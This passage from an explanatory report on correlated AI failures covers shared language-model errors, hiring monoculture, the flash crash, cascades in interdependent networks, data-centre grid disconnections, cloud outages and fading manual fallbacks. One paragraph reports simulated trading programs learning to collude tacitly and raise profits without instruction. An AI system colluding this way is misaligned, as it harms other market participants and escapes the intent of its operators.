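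The theorem shows that such an algorithm exists, but not that most algorithms are like this. In the example, the harm occurs only if the algorithm ranks well between about 89.4 and 96 per cent of the time. Below that range, an employer whose rival has the algorithm will keep its own judgement, and above it, two employers sharing the algorithm find the star more often than two people judging separately. The model also assumes that the two employers' own mistakes are independent. This favours human recruiters, whose mistakes may be correlated because they have read the same management books and share the same prejudices.

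### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

Kleinberg and Raghavan's employers share the same ranking, but real employers can choose among models from many companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether that choice makes much difference. They compared pairs of language models that had answered thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, looking at the questions both models got wrong. If models chose among the wrong answers at random, they would sometimes choose the same one by chance.

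| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

This measure shows only what happens when two models are both wrong, not how often they are. It still matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. If the models make different mistakes, they will disagree, and a person can look into it. If they make the same mistake, the second model will mark the first one's error as correct. For this reason, when Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself.

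More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, where known, shared designs. This is the pattern in the hospital calculation, where p falls and β rises. A few pairs were especially close. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has publicly described a connection between them.

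Kim and colleagues then used real CVs to simulate a job market in which every employer had the same job description and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a language model at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That is well below the 75 per cent who would have got none if every employer had used the same model, but far above the 0.3 per cent or so (0.75²⁰) expected if the employers had ranked people at random.

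Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case 20 good recruiters would have rejected them too. A random ranking is also a strange ideal for hiring. Kim and colleagues cite an argument by Peng and Garg that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because roughly the same number of people still find work and those with offers have more employers to choose from. But that doesn't help an applicant whom every employer has wrongly rejected.

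In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI models make similar forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. Spiro suspected that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions most likely to be affected. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of "yes".

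The figure of 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads will make the same error on every toss, a correlation of 1, although neither is biased and neither copied the other. Some of what happens in the world is similarly unpredictable, and this adds a shared error to every forecast. Spiro notes that correlations among human forecasters usually lie between 0.1 and 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. Metaculus users did much better than the models on the same questions, which suggests that a good part of the models' shared error was avoidable. However, the users could follow the news, while the models saw only each question and its background description.

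Errors that forecasting models share become more dangerous if people adopt them. Spiro checked whether the Metaculus crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts on 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd had moved slightly towards them, but the movement disappeared once Spiro accounted for the crowd's general progress towards the right answer.

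This is very weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and that reliable detection would need about 500 such questions. The "after" forecasts were also the first ones recorded from February 2023, only two months after ChatGPT's release. The three models in the study did not exist yet, so nobody could have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so they have less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

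In a third comparison, Spiro found that human biases before ChatGPT varied by topic in much the same way as the models' biases, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from people, in which case AI would be strengthening an old common cause more than adding a new one. But the comparison covers only five topics, too few to establish much.

### How much agreement is too much?

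The coin example is a special case of a broader objection. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that researchers can only call agreement excessive relative to a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can decide the result. The objection is more credible because Garg also worked on the correlated-errors study and Raghavan helped prove the monoculture theorem.

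Suppose two models each get half of all questions right. If their results were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong half of the time. But suppose half of the questions are easy, so each model has a 90 per cent chance of getting them right, and the other half are hard, so each has a 10 per cent chance. The models will then both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²), even if they have nothing in common beyond the test.

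To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues borrowed *item response theory*, which psychologists use to analyse exams. It gives the probability that model j gets item i right as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers treated each answer choice as a separate item, so that a tempting wrong answer counts as a hard item. When they applied this method to the two leaderboards, the excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

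A second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests that this result does not dispose of the evidence for monoculture. Nobody knows in advance which questions are hard, so the method estimates difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method rates the questions there as hard and detects no excess agreement. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, which is hard to believe because they come from a single company. The correlation appeared once the researchers added models from elsewhere. The same thing happened with 40 models of one type, random forests, that they trained to predict people's incomes. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. For Helm, they conclude that the data cannot show whether the models are fairly independent or so alike that the method fails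 to detect their similarity.

The objection undermines any claim that language models agree "too much" in absolute terms, including the simplest reading of the 60 per cent figure, but it doesn't change how often they fail together. If every bank's model wrongly rejects the same borrower, the borrower gets no loan, whether the models share a flaw or the case was hard. In the beta-factor model, a hard case counts as a common cause. The objection also doesn't affect the monoculture theorem, which assumes that the employers share one algorithm. And difficulty alone can't easily explain why the Google and Writer models were so much closer to each other than to the rest.

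Why models fail together affects both the remedy and whether AI deserves any blame. If they fail together because some cases are hard for everyone, buying a different model won't help, and human experts would probably have failed on many of the same cases. If the cause is shared training data, different data might help, and AI may have introduced a failure that would not have happened otherwise. It would therefore be most useful to compare the AI systems with whatever they replaced. A bank could give a sample of old loan applications to its current model, its competitors' models and several experienced loan officers working separately, then count how often all the models make the same mistake and how often all the officers do.

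### When correct systems act alike in financial markets

Trading systems can work correctly and still do harm by acting alike. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint account published that September by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a mutual fund company had started an automated programme to sell 75,000 futures contracts that tracked the main US share index and were worth about $4.1 billion. The programme was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

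High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the programme sell faster. As prices fell, many other firms' systems automatically paused trading, as designed, in case the data were wrong or the risk had become too high. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers, and some shares in large companies briefly traded for a penny.

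The crash combined both kinds of joint failure. The programme and the high-frequency traders reinforced each other in a feedback loop, which resembles a cascade. The pauses had a common cause, because many firms had given their systems similar rules and all the systems were responding to the same falling prices. Recovery began after the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, long enough for buyers to return. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the futures market that day, but the pauses would have removed buyers whatever had started the fall.

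Regulators worry that newer AI could make such episodes more likely. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar models could take increasingly similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. It added that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many lenders to misjudge the same risk. Both warnings describe what could happen and are not based on a crisis caused by AI.

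The experimental evidence is more mixed. Hansen and Lee (*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, 2025) repeated a classic herding experiment with language models as the traders. Each trader receives a private, imperfect clue about an asset's value and can see what earlier traders did. Human traders sometimes ignore their own clue and follow the crowd. The models relied more on their own clues and so herded less than people did, but they followed others when the researchers told them to maximise profit and following was the profitable choice.

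AI traders could still move together without copying one another. The experiment measured herding, which means copying, and it gave the traders different clues. In a real market, thousands of traders might give the same news to the same few models. They could then all sell within seconds, and a test for copying would not detect this. The shared forecasting errors that Spiro measured make this possibility worth taking seriously, though that study did not involve trading. A better experiment would give several companies' models the same public news, measure how often they place the same order, and compare the results with those of human traders.

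Separate AI systems can also behave alike because they learn in similar ways. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), simulated a market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs learned to compete less aggressively and earned higher profits, without communicating or being told to collude. In some conditions, this happened because every program had wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable. Because the study used simple programs in a simulated market, it shows a possible mechanism but not how common the behaviour is on real exchanges.

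### Does it help to use several vendors?

Many companies try to protect themselves by buying AI from more than one supplier. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, a report from Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published on 23 November 2026, warns that this may protect them less than they expect. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, the report distinguishes *concentration*, where many organisations rely on the same provider or infrastructure, from *correlation*, where apparently unrelated systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. A second vendor can keep a company running when the first has an outage, unless both depend on the same underlying supplier, but it offers much less protection against correlation.

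Whether failures are independent is especially important to an insurer. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of making a claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will almost never see more than 25. If a tenth of the risk comes from a shared cause, the average is still ten, but about once in a thousand years all 1,000 companies claim together. The insurer could collect premiums for decades without noticing the difference. Zurich expects correlated failures to show up first as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at companies with no obvious connection.

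The St. Gallen researchers based their report on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich executives, so it mainly reflects the worries of people at one large insurer. The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely the losses could spread. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that this scheme is only conceptual and gives no probabilities of failure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) adds that the study did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost.

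The report also suggests watching the insurance market for early signs of trouble, such as rising premiums and new exclusions. So far the signs are modest. Cueto cites a Reuters report from August 2026 that insurers including QBE and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. This could mean the risk is small, or that insurers have not yet found a way to measure it.

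In Kim and colleagues' analysis of language models, two models from the same company chose the same wrong answer only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm, and 7 points more often on Hugging Face, than otherwise similar models from different companies. Changing vendor while keeping the same kind of model would therefore remove only a small part of the agreement. Using several vendors can also add little in forecasting. If forecasters from three vendors are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging them reduces the typical squared error by about 15 per cent, as much as averaging about 1.2 independent forecasters would. Three independent forecasters would reduce it by 67 per cent.

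One likely reason is that vendors train their models on much of the same data. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how far better training methods could reduce the chance that several models trained on a single dataset all make a mistake about the same person. They found that this depends on why the models make mistakes.

Sometimes a model fails because of chance in training. Most training methods include random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, and some of these choices produce a model that misjudges a particular applicant. Retraining on the same data with new random choices may produce a model that judges the applicant correctly. Cohen and colleagues proved that, for training methods with a certain kind of stability, the chance that every model fails on such an applicant shrinks exponentially as the number of models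 grows.

Retraining on the same data does little to fix a failure caused by that data. Suppose that one qualified applicant in a thousand comes from an unusual background, and that a dataset contains 1,000 randomly chosen people. There is a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that it includes nobody from that group. Every model trained on it may then reject these applicants while scoring very well overall, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. The dataset would need about 4,600 people to reduce this chance to 1 per cent, and about 13,800 to reduce it to one in a million. Cohen and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for extra data. Their results concern simple yes-or-no decisions, but the problem of a missing group does not depend on the type of model.

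Vendors could also train on separate data, which makes the gaps in their models' knowledge more independent, but each model may then have less to learn from and make more mistakes of its own. A single vendor has little reason to accept that, because customers compare products by accuracy and everyone shares the benefit of independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan's employers face the same problem. Random adjustments when a model is running do not seem to be a substitute for separate data. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, found that the models of the time wrote book reviews and computer code with less variety than human examples, and that changing the prompts or adding randomness did not solve the problem. The less varied code was more often correct and efficient, but if many companies use such code, they may also share its security flaws.

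A backup that works differently can protect better than a second excellent model. Suppose a hospital's main AI system fails 1 per cent of the time. If the hospital adds an equally good model that shares half of the first one's failures, both fail together about 0.5 per cent of the time. If it instead adds a crude check, such as a rule never to let stocks fall below a week's supply, and that check fails 10 per cent of the time but for unrelated reasons, both fail together only 0.1 per cent of the time. It is difficult to know whether the reasons really are unrelated. The hospital could run both systems on several years of past cases and count the joint failures, but with rates this low it would need thousands of cases to tell the two options apart.

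## Shared suppliers and infrastructure that depends on AI

A backup can also fail because it depends on the same supplier as the main system. A hospital may have AI products from two different companies, but if both run in the same data centre, an outage there will take down both.

### The AI supply chain

An AI product comes at the end of a supply chain with six main layers.

1. *Chips.* Companies such as Nvidia design the processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced ones.
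2. *Power.* Data centres full of these chips need a constant supply of electricity, and usually water for cooling.
3. *Cloud.* Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others run large data centres and rent out computing over the internet.
4. *Model provider.* Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train AI models and run them, largely on rented computers.
5. *Software vendor.* Another company builds a product, such as a note-taking tool for doctors, that sends each request to a provider's model.
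6. *User.* A hospital, a bank or a private person uses the product, often without knowing which model or cloud it needs.

Existing data centres could keep running for years if chip production stopped, though they would struggle to expand, whereas users of a cloud region would notice within seconds if it stopped.

A *dependency graph* shows each supplier, system or user as a point, called a *node*, with an arrow to everything it needs. The graph also has to show which of those things can replace each other. A vendor needs both a model and a cloud, but a hospital with two vendors can get by with either one. A *single point of failure* is a node whose loss alone would stop the service.

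Suppose a clinic pays two vendors for software that writes up doctors' notes. The vendors use models from different providers, but both providers rent computers in the same cloud region. The region is down for 0.1 per cent of the year, about nine hours, and each vendor is down for another 0.5 per cent because of its own faults. The vendors' own faults coincide for only about 13 minutes a year, so cloud outages cause nearly all the time the clinic spends without either product. Adding a third vendor that depends on the same region would prevent at most those 13 minutes of downtime.

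The clinic would struggle to discover this, because its contracts name only the two vendors. Even technology companies can have dependencies that their customers don't know about. On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud failed in many countries at once. Cloudflare, an internet company that many businesses treat as separate from the big clouds, then had an outage of almost two and a half hours, because one of its storage services relied partly on Google Cloud.

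CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two ways AI can put critical infrastructure at risk. The AI systems that operators use can fail or have weaknesses, and attackers can use AI against those operators. The clinic's problem fits neither description, because both models work and there is no attacker.

### Tight coupling

A shared supplier is more dangerous if its failure spreads before anyone can react. The sociologist Charles Perrow called this condition *tight coupling* in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, each step has to follow the last without delay, and there is little spare stock and few substitutes. A chemical plant is tightly coupled, unlike a university, where a cancelled lecture can take place the next week.

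The hospitals that cut their stock of a heart drug from thirty days to three made their patients more dependent on steady deliveries from the warehouse. With the old stock, nobody would have gone without the drug during a week's stoppage.

Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both tightly coupled and complex. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot easily see. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties but few accidents, which they credited to constant training and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. The dispute is hard to settle because Perrow's theory does not give an accident rate, so a long run without accidents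 is compatible with it. The theory is still useful for comparing how fast a disturbance spreads with how fast someone could respond.

### When two networks need each other

Cascades can be much worse when two networks depend on each other. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, calculated how much worse in a simple case. Their example is a network of power stations and a network of the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and a node (a station or a computer) works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main cluster of its own network.

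1. An accident knocks out some power stations at random.
2. The computers that they supplied lose power.
3. Some of the remaining computers are now cut off from the main cluster, so they stop as well.
4. The power stations that relied on those computers shut down, which cuts off further stations, and the process repeats until no more nodes fail.

The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) describes this as a feedback mechanism in which failures pass back and forth between the networks until the process settles.

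Suppose that each node has k links on average, placed at random, and that a share p of the nodes survives the initial accident. A single network keeps a large connected cluster only if kp is greater than 1. Otherwise, someone following links from node to node would reach less than one new surviving node at each step, on average, and soon come to a dead end. The threshold for a single network is therefore

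p = 1/k

Buldyrev and colleagues proved that the threshold for two interdependent networks with the same k is

p ≈ 2.4554/k

With four links per node, the thresholds are 0.25 and about 0.61. A single network holds together until it has lost 75 per cent of its nodes, but the interdependent pair collapses after losing just under 39 per cent. Their equations give these results for very large networks with four links per node:

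| Nodes removed at random | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 60% | 26% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The pair goes from 37 per cent working to nothing when the initial damage rises by two percentage points. The reason is in the equations. In a single network, the chance g that a surviving node belongs to the main cluster satisfies

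g = 1 − e^(−kpg)

In the pair, a survivor has to be connected in both networks. If g is now its chance of being connected in one of them, its chance of working is g², and the equation becomes

g = 1 − e^(−kpg²)

When g is small, g² is much smaller, so a small cluster cannot sustain itself. The working part of the system is therefore either large or absent.

The collapse can also slow partway through, so an operator who saw only the middle rounds might reasonably conclude that the worst was over. If 40 per cent of the nodes are removed, the share still working falls from 60 per cent to 53, 43, 39 and 36 in the first four rounds. It then falls by only about two points a round for several rounds, before dropping from 18 per cent to 11 and then to zero.

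Buldyrev and colleagues found that two networks that depend on each other are more vulnerable to random failures when some nodes have many more links than others. A single network with a few highly connected nodes, or *hubs*, is unusually robust to random failures because the hubs usually survive and hold it together. In an interdependent pair, however, a hub may rely on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node does.

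Interdependent networks can avoid sudden collapse if enough of their nodes can work independently. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) reviews simulations in which some nodes could work without the other network, as computers with emergency power can when the grid fails. The networks still collapsed suddenly when 80 per cent of nodes were dependent, but they shrank gradually, as a single network does, when only 10 per cent were.

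These results can't be used to estimate how much damage a real power grid can take, because real grids are not random graphs. Most lines connect places that are close together. Electricity also follows physical laws rather than the shortest path, so when a line fails, its current moves to other lines and can overload one far away. The model leaves this out. It also treats any station cut off from the main cluster as useless, although a hospital generator can keep one building running. A standard dataset for the grid of the western United States has about 2.7 links per node. There is no good reason to believe the formula's prediction that a grid this sparse and an equally sparse control network would both collapse after a random loss of about 8 per cent of nodes.

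The best-known example is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003, which Havlin and colleagues say is explained by the coupling between power and communications. In their simulation, which uses a map of Italy and connects each communications server to the nearest power station, one failed station brings down more than half of the system. European grid operators traced the actual blackout to a Swiss power line that touched a tree and to the overloading of other lines that followed. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can turn gradual failure into sudden failure, but weak evidence about where the threshold lies for any real system.

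### AI needs infrastructure, and infrastructure uses AI

AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. They add that AI will gradually replace human workers, leaving fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse a decision.

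They mainly compare AI adoption to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. They expect AI to repeat the pattern with higher stakes. They recommend applying established standards and practices for resilient technology to AI now, before it is so deeply built into infrastructure that changes become too expensive. They address both governments and companies, and think the current investment boom can cover the cost.

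Detailed rules about AI models might lock in the wrong standards, because models change every few months and nobody yet knows which standards they need. That risk is much lower for rules requiring emergency power, manual controls or a second communications line, which are useful whichever model an operator buys.

American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that disruptions at data centres could cause cascading failures in other critical systems. A report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) uses the US government's criteria for critical infrastructure to define AI infrastructure as a sector and map its links to the other critical infrastructure sectors.

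AI's need for power is much easier to measure than infrastructure's need for AI. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey forecast that data centres worldwide will need 171 to 219 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 60 in 2023, with AI accounting for around 70 per cent of capacity. How much infrastructure depends on AI varies with what the AI does. A grid operator that loses an AI forecast of tomorrow's demand can use an older method or last week's figures, but one that loses an AI system switching its power lines has seconds to find an alternative. In the terms of the network model, much of today's dependence on AI is probably partial, but it becomes less partial as operators move from using AI for advice to using it for control.

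### When data centres leave the grid together

The best-documented failures involving both AI infrastructure and the power grid occur when data centres stop drawing power all at once. A grid must balance supply and demand from second to second. When a lot of demand disappears, the voltage rises and the frequency of the current goes above its normal 60 hertz. Grid planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for an equally sudden loss of demand.

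On 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, describes what followed in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Equipment on the line cut the power and then reconnected it automatically, because many faults, such as lightning strikes, last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so every attempt to reconnect caused another voltage dip. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

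Many of the data centres had a protection system that counted voltage dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. Somebody then had to switch the site back by hand. At the third dip, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. The rules for the power line and the data centres were each sensible, but nobody had checked how they would work together.

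Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* gives the number of data centres as 60. Its headline makes the event sound closer to disaster than NERC's review does. According to NERC, neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, though operators had to lower the voltage.

A similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation of preliminary findings, reports that a wire came loose from a Virginia power line at 7:56 a.m., apparently because badly tightened bolts had let a joint overheat. About 2,970 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid, followed just over a minute later by another 1,099 megawatts. The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, or about 22 per cent of all demand on the network of the local utility, Dominion Energy.

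PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, attributes the later drop to the earlier one. When the first data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, and other data centres disconnected to protect themselves. The later drop was therefore a cascade, while the initial drop had a common cause, because many sites reacted to the same voltage dips.

Dominion's timeline also allows another explanation for the later drop. There were two more attempts to reconnect the damaged line in the 15 seconds before the drop, so some sites may have disconnected because their protection systems had counted too many voltage dips. If high voltage was the cause, faster voltage control would help prevent a repeat. If the dip count was the cause, the data centres would need different settings. Recordings from each site would show which protection acted first.

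The grid coped because it was large and its operators acted quickly. PJM had power stations reduce their output and brought the system back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow thirty. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. Customers were back on the grid within half an hour, and the data centres kept running on their own generators. But the loss was two and a half times as large as the earlier ones. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, complained that the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early.

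AI is one reason that so much electricity demand is now concentrated in so few places, but it would be an exaggeration to call either event a failure caused by AI. The data centres in Virginia also host websites, company records and films, and the published accounts do not separate out the AI computing. The failure passed from the grid to the data centres and back through the voltage, but none of these accounts mentions a loss of AI tools that PJM or Dominion needed to run the grid. For the failure to disrupt grid operations in that way, the data centres' backup power would also have had to fail, and the grid operators would have had to depend on the AI systems inside.

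### Warnings from the grid regulators

NERC has become steadily more worried about unexpected disconnections. NERC (2026) reports numerous cases since 2022, in both the eastern and the Texas grids, that planning studies had not predicted. Some involved cryptocurrency mines rather than data centres. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that these losses happen within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses", which is close to the definition of tight coupling.

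On 4 May 2026, 11 weeks before the July event, NERC issued its most serious type of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Under the alert, grid companies should take seven actions. These include finding out each data centre's protection settings, working out how much demand could disappear at once, testing new sites with the voltage 10 per cent too high and 10 per cent too low, installing recorders, and having a direct line to the people running each site. Companies had to report their progress, but the actions are not mandatory and there are no penalties for ignoring them.

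On 16 July, six days before that event, the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards by the end of the year. These are the initial phase of NERC's plan, and further standards are to follow in 2027 (FERC, 2026). The initial standards will not specify how large a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate without disconnecting. This requirement, known as *ride-through*, will come last, although it bears most directly on the Virginia events.

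PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026) covers existing sites that grow to 50 megawatts or more from November 2026, with separate terms for projects already under way by then. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November.

Wind and solar plants provide a precedent for fixing this kind of problem. Many used to disconnect during minor disturbances because of their settings, and in 2019 PJM and its members agreed voluntary ride-through guidelines for them. Data-centre owners have a reason to resist similar changes, since disconnecting early protects their expensive equipment while everyone on the grid shares the risk. Henry's *Large Load Risk*, written for the Texas reliability organisation, treats data centres' sudden transfers to backup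 power as a threat to grid stability there too.

The same backup generators can also help the grid. In its winter assessment of November 2026, NERC expected demand to rise in 21 of 23 regions, partly because of data centres. According to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter*, grid operators can seek emergency authority to make data centres switch to their generators if electricity runs short. Switching on request relieves the grid, unlike sixty data centres disconnecting without warning, which disturbs it.

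### What past outages show

Shared suppliers of software and computing have already failed on a large scale, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

| Failure | Duration | Scale | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Faulty file online for 78 minutes; repairs took days | About 8.5 million Windows computers | An update to security software |
| OpenAI, 10 June 2025 | More than ten hours | ChatGPT and products built on OpenAI's models | A routine update that cut servers off from the network |
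| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | More than seven hours to full recovery | Google services worldwide, and companies that relied on them | Blank fields in an automatic policy change |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | About 15 hours | More than 17 million user reports of trouble | Two automated programs that interfered with each other |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Nearly six hours, the worst of it about three | Many websites, including X and ChatGPT | An oversized file for a model that detects bots |

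CrowdStrike, which sells software that protects company computers from attack, released a faulty update that required 21 inputs when the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The company's checks missed the mismatch. Computers that installed the update crashed, and crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike soon withdrew it, but machines that couldn't start often couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The episode shows how much damage a supplier can do by sending one change to every customer at once. No AI model caused it, but AI providers can also change a model for all their customers at once.

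The Amazon outage began when two programs that maintain the internet addresses of an Amazon database left it with no address, so other services could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but the outage lasted 15 hours because the failure had cascaded. The service that starts new virtual computers relied on the database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear, and further services relied on those computers.

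Cloudflare's outage is the closest of the five to an indirect chain from AI. The company uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a website visitor is a person or a program (a bot). A database change doubled the size of a file the model uses, and the software that handles customers' traffic crashed because the file was too large. Testing how well the model recognises bots would not have detected this problem.

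OpenAI's outage affected both ChatGPT users and companies that had built products on its models. A company can prepare by keeping an account with another model provider. But if thousands of companies have the same plan, they will all switch in the same hour, and the other provider may not have enough chips to serve them. A company testing its backup alone would not detect this problem, because the other customers would not be switching at the same time.

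Similar problems continued in 2026, including an outage at Microsoft in November. In the autumn, Digital Journal reported that a power outage had hit Google Cloud and disrupted British banks, so the failure spread from the power supply to the cloud provider and then to its customers. In *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, also published in Digital Journal, Sandle (2026) argues that banks need to keep their AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks, as well as keep their models accurate.

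None of these failures became a catastrophe, partly because engineers could reverse each fault once they had found it, usually within hours. Many systems were also unaffected. The CrowdStrike file crashed fewer than 1 per cent of the world's Windows computers, and no Apple computers. Power, water and telephones mostly kept working, so repair crews could travel, communicate and log in. People could also do without most of the failed services for a day.

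A much worse outage would probably also have to disable the means of repair. A mild case occurred in October 2021, when Facebook disconnected itself from the internet for about six hours and lost many of the internal tools its engineers would have used to investigate. If a long power cut stopped the telecommunications that grid crews needed to restore power, the repair could take far longer than the original fault alone would require. Telecommunications companies keep backup batteries and generators for this reason, but the batteries and fuel last for hours or days rather than months.

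The record of quick recoveries is reassuring about ordinary faults, but it includes too few outages to show how often a failure lasts for weeks. Those recoveries also depended on what people did in the meantime. During the CrowdStrike failure, airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand and nurses went back to paper charts, which they could do because they still knew how.

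## What happens when people can no longer do the work themselves

A *fallback* is a way to keep a service running without the AI system, usually by having people do the work by hand, as airline staff and nurses did during the CrowdStrike failure. A good fallback limits the effects of an outage to queues and overtime, but without one the service stops until someone repairs the system.

The harm from an outage grows with its length and with the share of the work that nobody can do by hand. For an office that pays pensions,

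late pensions = pensions due per day × share nobody can process by hand × days of outage

Suppose a pension office has 1,000 pensions to pay each day. In its first year of using an AI system to check claims and release the money, it still has 40 clerks who recently did the job by hand. By the tenth year it has 12 clerks, and only five of them ever learned the manual method. Those five are out of practice and the old forms are gone, so they work at half the earlier speed.

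| | Year one | Year ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks who know the manual method | 40 | 5 |
| Pensions each can process by hand in a day | 20 | 10 |
| Total processed by hand in a day | 800 | 50 |
| Share nobody can process | 20% | 95% |
| Late after a two-day outage | 400 | 1,900 |
| Late after a ten-day outage | 2,000 | 9,500 |

In year ten, the same outage delays nearly five times as many pensions, even if the AI system has improved. If outages had become one-fifth as frequent over the decade, the average number of late pensions per year would be about the same, but more of them would be late at once. The formula also understates the harm from long outages, because many pensioners can manage for two days without money but not for ten.

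Manual capacity fell by a factor of 16. Job cuts account for a factor of about 3.3, new clerks who never learned the method for 2.4, and slower work for 2. Refresher training for the five clerks would reverse only the slowdown, raising the daily total from 50 to 100.

### How a fallback disappears

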